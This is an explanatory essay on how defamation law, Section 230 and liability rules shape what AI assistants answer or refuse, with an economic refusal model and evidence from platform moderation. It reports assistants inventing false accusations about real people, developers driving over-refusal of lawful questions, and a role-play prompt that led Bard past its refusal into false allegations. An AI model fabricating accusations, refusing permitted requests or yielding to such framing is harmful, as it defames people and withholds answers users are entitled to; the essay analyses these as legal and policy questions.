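# Conduit or speaker: how liability law shapes what AI assistants say

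## Conduits, distributors, publishers and speakers

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that composes answers to requests in ordinary language. Some answers can do harm, for example by accusing a real person of a crime that never happened or giving advice that injures whoever follows it. Liability law determines who, if anyone, must pay for such harm, and for AI assistants much depends on whether the company passed on someone else's information or spoke for itself. In the United States, the arguments concern Section 230, a statute that shields online services from liability for information others provide, and the older law of defamation (false statements that damage a reputation), negligence and defective products. The European Union exempts some online services from liability if they meet certain conditions. China holds the provider of an AI service responsible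 for the service's content as its producer. Each rule also gives companies a reason to change what their assistants will and will not answer.

### A question and a false answer

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator from Tennessee, learned how Google's language model Gemma had answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma had produced a false story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) wrote that nobody had ever made such an accusation, that the trooper did not exist, that the year of the campaign was wrong, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles. She called the answer an act of defamation. According to Nusca (2025), Google responded that it had built Gemma for programmers and researchers and had not meant it for factual questions.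 Google also withdrew the model from AI Studio, its service for programmers.

It is hard to say who made the statement about Blackburn. No newspaper had printed it, nobody at Google had written it or read it before it appeared on screen, and the user had only asked a question.

### Four older roles

Defamation law has long sorted the people who handle a statement by how much they know about it and how much they control it.

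A conduit carries other people's messages without choosing or changing them. The usual example is a telephone company, and the New York Court of Appeals' *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974) shows how far its protection can extend. A broadcaster in Buffalo urged listeners to call two telephone numbers, where a recording accused a bishop of fathering children by women and girls in his church. The recording ran on equipment leased from the telephone company. The bishop complained and a company manager listened to the message, but the messages continued, and the court still ruled for the company. Judge Gabrielli, concurring, reasoned that the company had no direct hand in spreading the words and that a public utility must make its equipment available for any legal use. He compared it to a firm that leases out a typewriter. A conduit ordinarily neither knows nor controls the content it carries,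 and on Gabrielli's reasoning it is not liable even after being told what a message contains.

A distributor passes on finished works by others. A bookseller, for example, chooses which titles to stock but not what is in them, and cannot have read them all. For this reason, the US Supreme Court in *Smith v. California* (1959) struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for possessing an obscene book whether or not they knew its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers under that threat would tend to sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. *Smith* was a criminal obscenity case, but defamation law has a similar rule. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law, someone who only delivers or transmits a third person's defamatory matter is liable only if he knows, or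 has reason to know, that it is defamatory (reprinted in Yale Law Tech, 2021).

A newspaper has more control than a bookseller because its editors read what they print and can cut it, correct it or leave it out. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), excerpted on the University of Oregon's *J385* course page, the Supreme Court described a newspaper as "more than a passive receptacle or conduit" because choosing the material is an exercise of editorial judgment. That control brings responsibility. Under the Restatement, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if he had originally published it, so a newspaper that prints a reader's false accusation cannot avoid liability just by attributing it to the reader.

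The author knows the words because he chose them, and is liable for them from the start. Britain's *Defamation Act 1996* defines an author as "the originator of the statement", but excludes anyone who did not intend to publish it at all. The same act gives a defence to people who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were helping to publish a libel. In US discussions of online services, the newspaper and the author usually appear together as "publisher or speaker", meaning someone the law treats as responsible for a statement as their own.

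### Kinds of liability

These roles say who might answer for a statement. A separate matter is what the injured person has to prove.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable no matter how careful it was. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) points out that English libel law is strict in that it does not require intention. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the Restatement makes it the minimum fault for defamation. Notice-based liability begins only once a company learns of unlawful content and fails to act. An immunity bars the claim even if the content is unlawful, though some immunities have conditions.

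### How an assistant composes an answer

The developer, meaning the company that trains the assistant and offers it to the public, starts with a body of text, much of it from the web, that is far too large for anyone to check by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which word comes next in that text. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model at this stage will generally not decline to answer a question. If a user asks what a person was accused of, the most likely continuation is an accusation, and the model fills in the details from whatever the training text associates with the name. One version of ChatGPT then in use generated the false claim that Lemley had misappropriated trade secrets, plausibly because he had written academic articles about trade secrets.

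Cleaner text would not fully cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that training of this kind leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof links generating statements to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The test for the simpler task mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and the model counts as judging a statement valid if it assigns it a high enough probability. Then:

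generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − (a calibration term)

For a person's birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny. The calibration term, which measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, is also small after this first stage of training. That leaves twice the judging error, which is large for a birthday absent from the training text because there is no pattern from which to infer the date. A related result is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong.

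Unlike a question about someone's birthday, "Was she accused?" has only one wrong answer, and this bound implies little about questions of that kind. But once a model has begun to tell a story, it has to supply a name, a year and a headline, and each of these has many plausible wrong choices.

After the first stage, the developer trains the model further on ratings and on examples of good answers, often written by paid contractors. People rate some answers. For others, as Henderson and colleagues describe, the model checks a draft against a written policy and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten version. This training teaches the model to decline some requests or add a caution. The ratings can also discourage caution. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Kalai and colleagues found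 a similar fault in the tests developers use to compare their models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a signal that marks a name as familiar switches that default off. The model declined when given an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", but when researchers artificially activated the familiarity signal, the model consistently produced the claim that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The method captures only a fraction of what happens inside a model, so it can't be assumed that Gemma failed in this way, but people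 who are somewhat known and little written about seem most exposed to such errors.

Google and Blackburn disagreed about how far all this excuses a developer. By her account, Google told her that such outputs are unavoidable and inherent in all language models. She replied in her second letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), that Gemini, Google's flagship model, invented nothing when given the same question, and that the harm therefore resulted from design choices. Gemini's answer to one question is weak evidence of how it behaves in general, but research gives her argument some support. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Fitting a model to text produces some falsehoods, but how many reach users depends on what the developer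 rewards afterwards.

Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model along with the question. This ties the answer loosely to sources. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of AI search engines in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Even a system that can only quote may mislead, as in a Google search result they found that presented a page's list of things not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do.

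The last influences on an answer are filters, which are separate programs or lists that block a request or an answer, and the user's own wording. In 2023 Bard, then Google's assistant, declined to say what Peter Henderson was accused of. When the request began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct, including invented quotations attributed to him.

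### Why the old roles fit badly

Unlike the telephone company, an assistant's developer has no existing message to carry, because the model generates the sentence. The developer has also trained the model towards the kinds of answer the developer prefers, which is much more than the typewriter firm in Gabrielli's example did.

Developers also differ from booksellers in having no fixed text to inspect or withdraw. A bookseller can read a book, or stop selling it after a complaint, but a model may answer the same question differently each time. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. Notice is therefore less useful to a developer than to a bookseller, and Binns and Edwards expect that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would struggle to guarantee that offending words never recur.

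A newspaper editor would have read the sentence before it went out, but no one at the developer did. "Author" is a closer fit, since the statement originated in the developer's system. But an author means what he writes, and the developer didn't choose this sentence and presumably didn't want it.

Users and the writers of the underlying texts are no better candidates. OpenAI's terms of service make users responsible for outputs, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls it absurd that, if a model systematically defamed a public figure, the people who had asked it questions would be liable. That objection seems right for someone who asks a neutral question, but less so for someone who requests a smear and then posts it. The writers of the underlying texts may never have made the claim in the output. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI search summary,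 partly because, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the summary contained assertions that appeared nowhere in the cited pages.

Some lawyers conclude that an AI assistant's output is only strings of words to which readers supply a meaning, and so contains no statement. Binns and Edwards are not persuaded, because technology companies have won free-speech protection in US courts for automated search results, and it is hard to justify treating automated output as speech for that purpose while denying that it can damage a reputation. They also reject what they call the "automation fallacy", the idea that an algorithm acts on its own while its owner merely looks on. An English judge accepted something close to that idea in 2009, when he held that Google did not publish its automated search snippets. Binns and Edwards reply that owners deliberately program and tune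 such systems for commercial ends.

Courts could also assign liability without identifying a speaker. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a model's creator should be liable for defamation when a defective design caused the publication, by analogy with older claims over human errors in designing or operating machines. Funk and Anderson, both practising lawyers, similarly suggest in *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that courts may look for fault in how a company designed, trained or deployed the model, or in its failure to correct false output after notice. This approach seems more workable because a company's decisions leave records, while an algorithm has no state of mind to examine. However, it requires a court to know what the company could have done differently.

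### What a developer can change

A developer can train the assistant to refuse certain requests, such as any question about whether a named person has committed a crime. This prevents the false story about Blackburn, but it also withholds the true answer that Richard Nixon was accused of destroying evidence to hide a burglary. Withholding that answer is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the assistant could have answered lawfully and safely.

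A developer can add a filter more quickly than it can retrain a model, and can aim the filter at a single name. Filters can fail when a user rephrases the request or the model rephrases the answer, and a filter on a name also affects everyone else who has that name.

Changes to training have a wider effect. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests so that they no longer penalise "I don't know". A developer could instead train a model to say only favourable things about people. Henderson and colleagues point out that this is technically easier than training for accuracy, because software can already distinguish praise from criticism very reliably, whereas automated fact-checking was still an open research problem when they wrote. However, such a model would give a slanted picture of anyone who has done real harm.

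With retrieval, the developer can choose which sources the assistant consults and how closely it must follow them, and can even restrict it to quoting them. Warnings that the user should check the answer are the easiest control to add, since they leave the answer itself unchanged. Funk and Anderson consider warnings insufficient on their own and recommend human review for sensitive subjects such as crime and health.

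All these controls work only if the developer still runs the system. Google could remove Gemma from AI Studio, but according to Blackburn, outside programmers had already built copies of the model into hundreds of other applications, where Google could no longer add a filter or a warning.

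## How a liability rule changes the decision to answer or refuse

Refusal is the crudest control a developer has, and how often the developer uses it depends partly on money. Each answer brings in a little revenue and carries some risk of a lawsuit. Liability rules change that risk, and a few also attach a financial cost to refusing. A simple model makes the rules easier to compare.

### The refusal threshold

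Suppose a developer gains b from answering a request, for example through subscriptions or advertising. The answer has a chance p of being unlawful, and if it is, the developer expects to lose L. This figure covers damages and legal fees, scaled down by the chance that the injured person never sues. On average, then, the answer costs the developer p × L. If refusing costs nothing, the developer answers whenever b exceeds p × L, and refuses any request with a risk above

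p* = b ÷ L

A developer that earns one cent from an answer and expects to lose $20 if the answer is unlawful will refuse when the chance of that is above one in 2,000. The user may value the answer at far more than a cent, but that affects the decision only if the developer can charge for that extra value.

Refusing may have a cost of its own, R, if a regulator fines the developer for it or an annoyed customer cancels. Answering then yields b − p × L and refusing yields −R, so the threshold rises to

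p* = (b + R) ÷ L

The risk p varies by request and by assistant, and some assistants guess far more often than others when they don't know the answer. The developer can also lower p, at a cost.

### How the rules change L and R

Immunity brings L close to zero. The threshold then exceeds 100%, so the developer has no legal reason to refuse anything, although it may still worry about its reputation.

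Under notice-based liability, L is zero until someone complains about a particular output, and then it jumps. The developer therefore lets the assistant answer freely at first and suppresses any output that draws a complaint.

Under strict liability, L is the full damages for every unlawful answer. Care is still worthwhile if it makes unlawful answers rarer, but it is no defence for the ones that still occur.

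Under a negligence rule, L depends on how much care the developer took. A developer that took enough care owes nothing, even for a false answer. To decide how much is enough, lawyers often use a formula that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It finds a defendant at fault for omitting a precaution if the burden of the precaution was less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the injury's size. Economists apply the formula to each additional precaution, comparing its cost with the expected harm it would prevent. For example, a developer that omits a $0.002 check is negligent if the check would have reduced expected harm by $0.09, but not if it would have reduced it by only $0.0018.

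US defamation law now generally requires at least negligence, and in some cases recklessness. *Law Proofing the Future* recounts that the first Restatement, in 1938, still applied strict liability to defamation.

A duty to serve raises R but doesn't change L. A telephone company that must carry every lawful call has such a duty, and China limits how often an assistant may refuse acceptable questions. If R and L are both large, the developer has to answer and pay for the consequences, so a lawmaker who imposes a duty to serve has a reason to reduce liability too.

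### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant receives a million requests about real people. Of these, 900,000 carry a 0.01% risk of a false and unlawful statement, 90,000 a 0.5% risk, and 10,000 a 5% risk. Each answer is worth $0.01 to the developer and $0.19 to the user. Each false statement does $20 of harm, and a court that finds the developer liable awards that amount. The developer can tell the three groups apart, and it can run a check that removes 90% of the false statements for $0.002 per answer.

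Net value in the table is the value of the answers minus harm and the cost of checks. It excludes damages because they only move money from the developer to the injured person. The figures for notice-based liability assume that one false statement in ten leads to a complaint, and that the developer suppresses that statement at no cost before it does any harm. These assumptions favor the rule. The last three columns repeat the calculation with harm and damages of $200.

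| Rule | Refusals ($20 harm) | False statements | Net value | Refusals ($200 harm) | False statements | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 0 | 1,040 | $179,200 | 0 | 1,040 | −$8,000 |
| Notice | 0 | 936 | about $181,300 | 0 | 936 | about $12,800 |
| Strict liability | 100,000 | 90 | $178,200 | 100,000 | 9 | $176,400 |
| Negligence | 0 | 185 | $196,100 | 10,000 | 54 | $185,220 |

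With immunity, the developer answers every question without checking the answers. The three groups produce 90, 450 and 500 false statements, which together cause $20,800 of harm.

Under strict liability with $20 of harm, an answer in the safest group costs the developer 0.2 cents in expected damages. The developer earns one cent per answer, so it answers. It skips the check, which would cost 0.2 cents and save only 0.18 cents. In the middle group, expected damages are ten cents without the check and one cent with it. The check brings the total to 1.2 cents, which is more than the developer earns, so it refuses. In the riskiest group, even a checked answer costs over ten cents, so the developer refuses.

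Under negligence, Hand's comparison requires the developer to run the check in the two riskier groups but not in the safest. The developer spends $200 on checks, answers every request and owes nothing for the 185 false statements that remain. Society gains $17,900 compared with strict liability, nearly all of it from the 90,000 middle-group answers that a strictly liable developer would withhold.

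That total does not show who bears the loss. The careful developer's assistant defames 185 people, who receive no compensation. Under strict liability, only 90 people are defamed, and the developer compensates all of them. Someone who cares more about the injured people than about the total could reasonably prefer strict liability here.

When each false statement does $200 of harm, the answers given under immunity do more harm than they are worth. A strictly liable developer now checks its answers even to the safest group of requests and still refuses the other two groups. Under negligence, the developer checks every answer it gives, and due care also requires it to refuse the riskiest group, where a checked answer worth 20 cents does a dollar of expected harm. A court might require only the check, in which case the developer would answer those requests too, leaving 104 false statements and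 a net value of $177,200, barely better than under strict liability.

### What the results depend on

Negligence does well in the example largely because the check is cheap. Without the check, at $20 of harm, a court could at most require the developer to refuse the riskiest group of requests, which would leave 540 false statements and a net value of $187,200. If the court would not treat an answer as careless in itself, the outcome would be the same as under immunity. At $200 of harm, a strictly liable developer without the check would refuse all million requests, because even the safest would earn one cent and cost two in expected damages. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI speech, and argue that the law should encourage investment in specific safety mechanisms. The example supports their position as long as such mechanisms exist and are affordable.

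The figures are also calculated as if everyone who is defamed recovers in full. In practice, only one stranger may see a false answer, and the person it describes may never hear of it. If only one victim in ten recovers, L under strict liability falls from $20 to $2. The developer then answers the middle group with the check and refuses only the riskiest, which raises net value to $195,120. Weak enforcement happens to offset the developer's small share of the benefit. But if only one victim in a hundred recovers, the check no longer pays for itself in the middle group under either rule, and false statements rise to 590.

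A negligence rule also requires that the court can find out what the developer did. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), a model of how to regulate social media, notes that to determine liability under this rule, a regulator must monitor a platform's effort. If nobody can tell whether the developer ran the check, the rule gives the developer no reason to pay for it. If a court instead infers carelessness from every false statement, it is in effect applying strict liability and can expect the same refusals.

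The developer's share of the benefit matters at least as much. If the developer kept the whole 20 cents, strict liability would produce the same 185 false statements and the same $196,100 as negligence, with no refusals. A penalty of 19 cents per refusal would have the same effect, since b + R would then equal the full value of the answer. Formal work on platforms reaches a similar conclusion. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares strict liability with negligence for platforms that earn money both from their users and from selling advertising or data. According to the summary of that work in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), how the platform sets its prices is a key factor in which rule gives it better incentives.

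### Collateral censorship

Lawyers encountered this mismatch between costs and benefits long before AI assistants, in disputes over message boards and other online services. Collateral censorship occurs when a private intermediary suppresses other people's speech, some of it lawful, to avoid liability for it. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, gives the example of a financial message board whose operator is liable for defamatory posts. The operator's safest course is to exclude any allegation of corporate wrongdoing, which removes a whistleblower's true report along with the malicious rumours.

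Any liability for speech deters some lawful speech. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, quotes the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick's warning that strict liability for defamation would deter true political information. Wu argues that intermediaries will suppress more speech than the original speakers would have withheld. People post to build a reputation, warn others, take revenge or express themselves, and the operator of a message board gets none of these benefits. Losing one post hardly changes any advertising revenue it earns. The operator also faces more risk than the speaker, because it has many posts to judge and little time, while the speaker knows the facts and may have evidence. In principle a speaker could pay the operator to take the risk, but bargaining over each post is too expensive.

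Replacing strict liability with liability only after notice might not solve the problem. If an operator removes whatever people complain about, anyone can get a true statement taken down by complaining about it.

It is harder to say whether an AI developer is in the position of Wu's operator. Wu would deny immunity to a supposed intermediary that has the incentives of an original speaker, and criticises courts for asking instead who "made up" the content. A developer looks like a speaker because its model composed the sentence, but its incentives are closer to an intermediary's. It has no grievance or conviction to express in an answer about a particular senator, and loses little by withholding the answer. However, a developer can make its answers more accurate, which a message board can hardly do for its users' posts. Wu's reasoning therefore seems a better argument for worrying about refusals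 than for giving developers immunity.

Spier and Van Loo also dispute the prediction that liability chills speech, arguing that judges and legislators accepted it on thin economic reasoning. They point out that platforms profit from the engagement that bad actors generate, that much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and that automated monitoring now makes prevention feasible. They cite research on medical devices by Galasso and Luo, who found that, on average, high liability increased demand for safer new technologies more than it discouraged innovation. Hylton (2007), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Immunity*, a paper that Microsoft helped to fund, takes a middle position, arguing that immunity is justified in some cases online, but in far fewer than US law protects, and that the case for holding services strictly liable for what others do is weak.

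Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, accept that liability could make many uses of AI commercially unviable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and write that they are "OK with this outcome". They compare the AI to a human employee, whose mistakes the company would have to answer for. They are right about the riskiest requests in the $200 example, because those answers do more harm than good even after a check. Their argument is weaker for the middle group, where the developer refuses to give answers that do more good than harm, only because the good goes to someone else.

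### Evidence of over-removal by online platforms

Most evidence on how companies respond to liability rules comes from online platforms, and the most detailed evidence concerns copyright. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from liability for users' infringements if they promptly remove material after a complaint. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) had legally trained reviewers examine each of 1,826 removal requests, randomly sampled from more than 108 million that reached a public archive over six months in 2013. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and 28.4% raised a substantive question, such as whether the law permitted the use. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, the share raising such questions was 70.2%, but one person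 had sent more than half of the requests. Without that person's requests, the share was 36.8%.

These figures count flawed requests, not wrongful removals, and 99.8% of the 108 million requests went to Google's web search. Google helped fund the project, though the funders did not direct the work or review it before release. The reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when information was missing, so the figures probably undercount flawed requests.

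Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and senders to learn how services handled such requests. Most services said they removed material when unsure, and four removed everything they were asked to. The threshold model predicts this. L is large because damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work. R is close to zero because users whose material is removed are unlikely to win a lawsuit against the service and almost never use the procedure for contesting a removal. One service with a careful review board described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Some smaller services with loyal users resisted doubtful requests, partly because they depended on those users' goodwill.

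The United States tried a different approach in 2018 with FOSTA, a law meant to hold online platforms accountable for prostitution and sex trafficking that they facilitate. Its effects are hard to isolate. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, recounts that federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertising, in the same month that FOSTA became law, and that many platforms then moved abroad. By 2021 prosecutors had used the law only once, according to GAO, because it was new and other laws had served them well. The New Republic took the findings as support for critics who had warned that FOSTA would push sex workers' advertising to the margins. Fear of liability may have led companies to withdraw from a whole category of activity, but GAO did not measure how much lawful speech disappeared, and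 the seizure alone might explain much of the change.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) also took effect in 2018 and exposed large social media platforms to fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal content promptly. Critics expected platforms to delete anything doubtful, but the companies' first reports gave little sign of this. According to Digiday, over half a year Twitter removed or blocked 11% of the content reported in 264,000 complaints, and YouTube removed or blocked 27% of the content reported in 215,000. The Counter Extremism Project (2019) concluded that the law had not led platforms to adopt a "take down, ask later" approach.

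Low removal rates are weak evidence, however, because they show that platforms rejected most complaints but not whether the posts they removed were illegal. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* found that the reports contained too little information to establish the law's effects. It also found that Facebook's numbers were not comparable because its complaint procedure was too hard to find. Facebook counted only 1,704 complaints in the same half-year.

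Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, used a stronger design. They collected all the tweets containing the word "refugee" that were still on Twitter, used software to score their toxicity, and compared users who had posted toxic tweets before the law with users who had not. After the law took effect, the toxicity of tweets by the most toxic quarter of users fell by 19% relative to its earlier average. The number of people using the affected platforms rose by 8.1% relative to other platforms and other countries. The researchers found no evidence that users withdrew from controversial political issues or complained more about censorship.

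This is the best evidence here against a large chilling effect, but the data did not include tweets that Twitter had deleted, so nobody could check whether lawful tweets had been removed. The authors say that any loss of free speech is hard to measure in this way. They also found that the most toxic users wrote less about terrorism and sexual violence after the law, which could mean less incitement, less lawful argument, or both.

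A study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech examined several thousand deleted comments, which Leuzinger says came from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media outlets and politicians in Germany, France and Sweden. Most of the comments were legal. Fear of fines is only one possible cause of the deletions. Tech Policy Press also lists the platforms' own hate speech rules, public pressure and concern for reputation. Page administrators can delete comments too, and a newspaper may remove a rude but lawful comment just because it wants a more civil discussion.

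### From platforms to assistants

These studies suggest that companies remove too much when wrongly leaving content up could ruin them and wrongly removing it has no consequences for them. NetzDG seems to have had milder effects than its critics feared, perhaps because platforms could reject individual complaints without much risk. Jiménez Durán and colleagues describe its fines as penalties for failing to remove hateful content promptly, a duty a platform could meet by running a working complaints system.

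These platforms usually have to choose between leaving a post up and taking it down. An AI developer can also check the facts, quote a source, or leave out the doubtful sentence and answer the rest, so the same legal pressure might block less content outright. A paying customer who gets too many refusals can cancel, which gives R a value even without a legal duty to answer. A social media user who loses a single post is more likely to stay.

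When a platform wrongly deletes a post, the author knows what he wrote and can protest. When an assistant refuses a question, there is no author to object, and the user can't tell whether the missing answer would have been true. Platforms also delete posts one at a time, while a developer that trains its model to avoid accusations against named people withholds answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Researchers could measure these refusals more easily than deletions on a platform, by asking an assistant the same lawful questions before and after a change in the law. The platform studies can't replace this test, because none of them observed a company that could make the speech itself more accurate.

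## Section 230 and whether an AI's answer is someone else's information

Before 1996, an American online service could make itself easier to sue by moderating what its users wrote. In October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy posted that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel, though the post may well have been true, since the firm's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. Four years earlier, a federal judge had treated Prodigy's rival CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, as a distributor, which is harder to hold liable. Together, the rulings suggested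 that a service was safest if it moderated nothing.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had proposed in the House. On a message board, it is usually clear who wrote a post. When an AI assistant composes an answer, the company's protection under Section 230 depends on whether that answer counts as information from someone else.

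### The test in the statute

The main protection, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A company must meet every part of this test to be protected.

An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many users access to a computer server. Henderson and colleagues think this almost certainly covers assistants that run online. A model that runs entirely on the user's device might fall outside the definition, though they point out that its developer could easily fix this by having the model contact a server, even just to check the time.

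Courts decide whether a claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker by looking at the duty it allegedly broke. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case about social media and children, Judge Nguyen explained that a claim is barred if the duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. Defamation claims, such as Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over its AI's statements about him, clearly treat the company as a publisher or speaker. Claims about a product's design may not, which is one advantage of suits like *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought over a chatbot and a teenager's death.

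The hardest element for an AI developer to prove is that the information came from another provider. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same sentence, and a company that is one of them loses its protection for that sentence even if the other party contributed more.

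Section 230 does not apply to some kinds of law, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. A federal prosecutor can charge a company over illegal images regardless of who made them, and a newspaper can sue over copied articles.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Courts have also used (c)(1) to protect removal decisions. For example, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta was acting as a publisher when it cancelled a Canadian news site's account (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*).

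Section 230's protection for moderation also covers moderation by AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024) reports a California case in which an artist sued X, formerly Twitter, for suspending his accounts. Judge Orrick rejected his argument that X lost that protection by using generative AI to enforce its rules. The artist's complaint was about X's treatment of his own material, and X did not become the author of that material by using software to assess it.

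### Material contribution

Several parties contribute to most published content, so courts need a way to decide how much a website can contribute before it loses Section 230's protection. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the full Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people looking for housemates. It required each user to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their preferences for housemates. Two fair housing groups argued that the website helped users discriminate unlawfully.

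The court held that a website becomes a co-developer of unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by writing the questions, requiring answers and using those answers to decide which listings each user saw. The website kept its protection for discriminatory comments that some users wrote in an open-ended "Additional Comments" box, because it had not asked for them.

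Under this test, the amount of editing matters less than its effect. The court noted that correcting a post's spelling or trimming it for length does not make an editor responsible for a libel in it. But if a user writes that someone "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes the word "not", the website has created the libel.

Roommates.com won in the end, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the fair housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate. Losing Section 230 protection only lets the plaintiff argue that the company broke some other law.

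### Four ways to build an assistant

Henderson and colleagues apply the test to four designs and conclude that a developer's protection depends heavily on which one it chooses.

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It writes new sentences, so they think Section 230 is unlikely to protect it in many cases. They allow for exceptions when the model copies a passage from its training text word for word, or when the user supplies examples and the model mostly reuses the user's material.

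The claim to Section 230 protection is strongest for a system that can only quote. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected the short extracts that Google displays under its search results. One extract placed words about a child indecency case right before Colin O'Kroley's name, because the two cases appeared next to each other in the source. O'Kroley had nothing to do with the indecency case, but the court reasoned that all the words came from a third party.

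Henderson and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a court would protect the seizure advice described earlier, in which a search result presented a list of things not to do as instructions. That error looks much like deleting the word "not". They also say that Section 230 will not protect a false context that the system adds to a quotation. *O'Kroley* suggests that this claim is too strong, at least when the false impression comes from careless trimming.

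Summarizing retrieved sources falls between quoting and composing freely. If a newspaper prints a false accusation and the assistant paraphrases it accurately, the developer can plausibly argue that the newspaper provided the information. If the assistant adds an arrest that appears in none of its sources, the developer has no other provider to point to. Henderson and colleagues add that a citation can make matters worse, because readers may think the newspaper reported the invented arrest. A court would have to determine how much of an answer came from its sources, perhaps sentence by sentence.

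Training on human feedback weakens the developer's position further, in their view. A company that pays contractors to write model answers looks like a company producing speech for its own website, which courts generally don't protect. Ratings that users give without the company's direction might still count as third-party information. But users can abuse those ratings. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay manipulated it into producing large amounts of harmful speech.

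The company that runs a model may also differ from the company that trained it. Henderson and colleagues think a website hosting only other companies' models is probably protected, even if the developers of those models are not.

### Does immunity reward leaving a model alone?

Henderson and colleagues warn that, under this analysis, a company might be immune if it repeats third-party content encouraging suicide word for word, but might lose its immunity if it trains its model to avoid such content. It would then be liable whenever the training failed. This would give companies the same reason not to intervene that *Stratton Oakmont* did in 1995.

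The warning is convincing for a company deciding whether to build a system that quotes or one that composes. It is less convincing for a company that already has a generative model. On Henderson and colleagues' analysis, a base model is unlikely to be immune either, so its developer has little protection to lose by training it further. A base model is also hard to sell, because it continues a text instead of reliably following instructions.

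Not all training should count against a developer under *Roommates.com*. If a developer rewards its model for admitting uncertainty and the model still invents a crime, the training did not contribute to the falsehood. But training the model to make any customer's sales pitch more persuasive could well contribute to a fraud. A court that drew this distinction would not hold safety training against developers. The danger Henderson and colleagues describe would come mainly from a court that treated every sign of control as authorship, as the judge in *Stratton Oakmont* did.

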